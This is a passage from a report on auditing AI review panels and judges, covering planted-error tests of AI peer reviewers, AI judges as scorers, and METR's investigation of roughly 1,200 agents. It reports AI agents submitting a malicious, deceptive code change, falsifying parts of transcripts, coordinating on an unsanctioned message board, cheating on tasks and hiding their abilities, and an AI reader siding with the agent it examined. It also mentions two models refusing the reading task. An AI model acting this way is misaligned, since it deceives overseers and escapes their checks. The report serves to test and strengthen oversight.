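Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both kinds of error in reviews of scientific papers. They took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and usually planted four errors in each of the others, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general text. The planted errors ranged from subtle to blatant and totalled 357, compared with Litvak's 100.

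Twelve systems reviewed the papers. One was Skepthical, the researchers' own panel of specialists, which runs on models from three companies, retrieves cited papers and checks calculations with code. The table compares it with GPT-5.5 working alone under three sets of instructions. The last two columns give the share of each reviewer's objections to the unaltered copies that were clearly false.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False objections, astrophysics | False objections, machine learning |
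|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence of instructions | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |

The panel's advantage over a single reviewer depends on which reviewer it is compared with. On astrophysics, Skepthical found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-5.5 with full instructions, but only 1.7 points more than GPT-5.5 with a short checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the checklist also led GPT-5.5 to make many more false objections on the clean copies, which the detection rates don't measure.

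Overall rates also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of error. With full instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics but only 18% of the citation errors, while Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors. An audit set needs enough cases of every kind of fault the panel is supposed to catch.

The designer of a panel that reviews an agent's actions needs to know its false-alarm rate, meaning how many harmless actions it blocks. The share of objections that are false is a different measure. Skepthical made 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly false. If a single objection were enough to reject a paper, though, Skepthical might have rejected all 15. Many of the other objections presumably identified real faults, since an unaltered paper can contain its authors' own mistakes. An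 action assumed to be harmless can also have faults, so people have to confirm that the actions used to measure false alarms are harmless.

### Using AI judges to score the test

Checking every review against every planted error would have taken people a long time, so Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. The judges were given each planted error and voted on whether a review had found it. Their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When three judges had no answer key and had to decide whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was false, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

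One of the researchers checked the detection scores on a single paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher did not, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the judges' scoring and 31.1% by the researcher's. Nobody did the same check on the false objections, where the judges agreed least with one another.

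The judges did not meaningfully favour reviewers from their own companies. A more serious concern is that Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical objections were false, and those made up half of all false objections. The module would probably accept objections it had raised itself, so the comparison may make Skepthical look better than it is.

AI judges are reasonable scorers when they only have to check whether a review found a known fault. When there is no answer key, people should do the scoring, or at least check a sample large enough to estimate how often the judges are wrong.

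### When people cannot read the record

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI working out what roughly 1,200 agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. The investigators had no answer key and far too much to read. Besides the long transcripts, the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Other AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators call them "often-unreliable".

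The investigators checked these AI readers partly by examining the evidence themselves and partly by asking another AI for a second review. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to someone's code. METR judged the first AI reader's account substantially misleading because it did not say that this was plainly malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader moved the analysis further from the investigators' own judgement by suggesting that the first had been too harsh, since the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

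The AI readers also made simpler mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, although the investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

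Hall and Thompson also quote the investigators' warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, for instance by making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsifications METR saw were small, but a panel should get its record from software the agent can't alter.

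Hall and Thompson tested AI readers on other transcripts, which people had already labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest readers caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. If an agent hid its abilities in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, such a reader would find about 80 of them, miss about 20 and raise 495 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not where someone must catch nearly every case. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task.

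An investigator can partly measure the readers' reliability by planting a few transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones. This would show how often the readers miss that kind of misconduct, but not how often they miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

### After a model changes

A new version of a model can change a panel's verdicts even when everything else stays the same. Guo gave the same conference papers to successive models and measured the share each rated as worth accepting. That share fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, on 183 randomly chosen papers. It fell by 53 points between an earlier and a later Gemini model on 60 papers. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

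Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then favoured 92% of papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. The conference announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, so nobody knows yet which version is closer to them, but a threshold set for one version would be badly wrong for the other.

Replacing only the critics can have much the same effect. Guo removed the scores from critiques by both versions of Opus and gave the critiques to GPT-6.1 Sol, which did not see the papers. It favoured acceptance for 35% to 38% of papers when it read the older model's critiques and for 1% when it read the newer model's. When rewritten in neutral wording, the newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older ones listed 12. A committed judge that receives longer lists of faults may likewise refuse more actions, even though neither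 the judge nor the agent has changed.

The two versions of Opus still ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. Setting a new threshold would therefore correct much of the change, but some papers would still get different verdicts. A designer should specify the exact version of each model where the provider allows it, and rerun the audit set before accepting a new version.

### Signs of trouble in use

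Once a panel is working, its designer no longer knows the correct verdicts and has to rely on indirect signs. Each of them also has a harmless explanation:

| Sign | Possible fault | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree almost every time | They share a blind spot or have stopped checking | The agent rarely proposes anything harmful | Plant faults that only one critic can see |
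| Refusals fall | A model has changed, or the agent has learned what passes | The agent has improved | Rerun the audit set |
| People override more refusals | False alarms have increased | People have become less careful | Have others label a sample of the overridden cases |
| Verdicts cite no evidence | The judge is guessing or copying a critic | The actions are trivial | Require a message, file or query for each verdict |

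A high approval rate among people is just as ambiguous, so Anthropic learned more from its planted commands than from its users' 97% approval rate on permission prompts.

Small changes in the number of refusals mean little. OpenAI's reviewer refused seven of 720 requests in the snapshot described earlier. If the true rate stayed at seven in 720, another batch of that size would still have three or fewer refusals about 8% of the time. A change is more likely to be real if it lasts over several batches or begins on the day a model was updated.

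The reasons behind a verdict can reveal faults that counts of verdicts do not. After Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions low for authorisation but still approved 16 of those 76, usually because the action seemed reversible or small. Software can easily detect a verdict that contradicts the reviewer's own finding if the full reports are saved. In an earlier run, the researchers could not explain ten of 17 misses because they did not have the complete reasons.

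Reading a random sample of approved actions is a poor way to find harmful ones that the panel missed. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the panel misses 10% of those, only about one approved action in 10,000 is harmful. People's time is better spent on approvals where the judge dismissed a serious objection and on the most destructive kinds of action.

The designer can also keep planting harmful actions among the real ones, using software to block the planted ones even if the panel approves them. If the panel normally misses 10% of planted actions and receives 20 a week, it should miss about two a week. Six or more misses in a week would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that many would justify pausing automatic approval until someone has found the cause.
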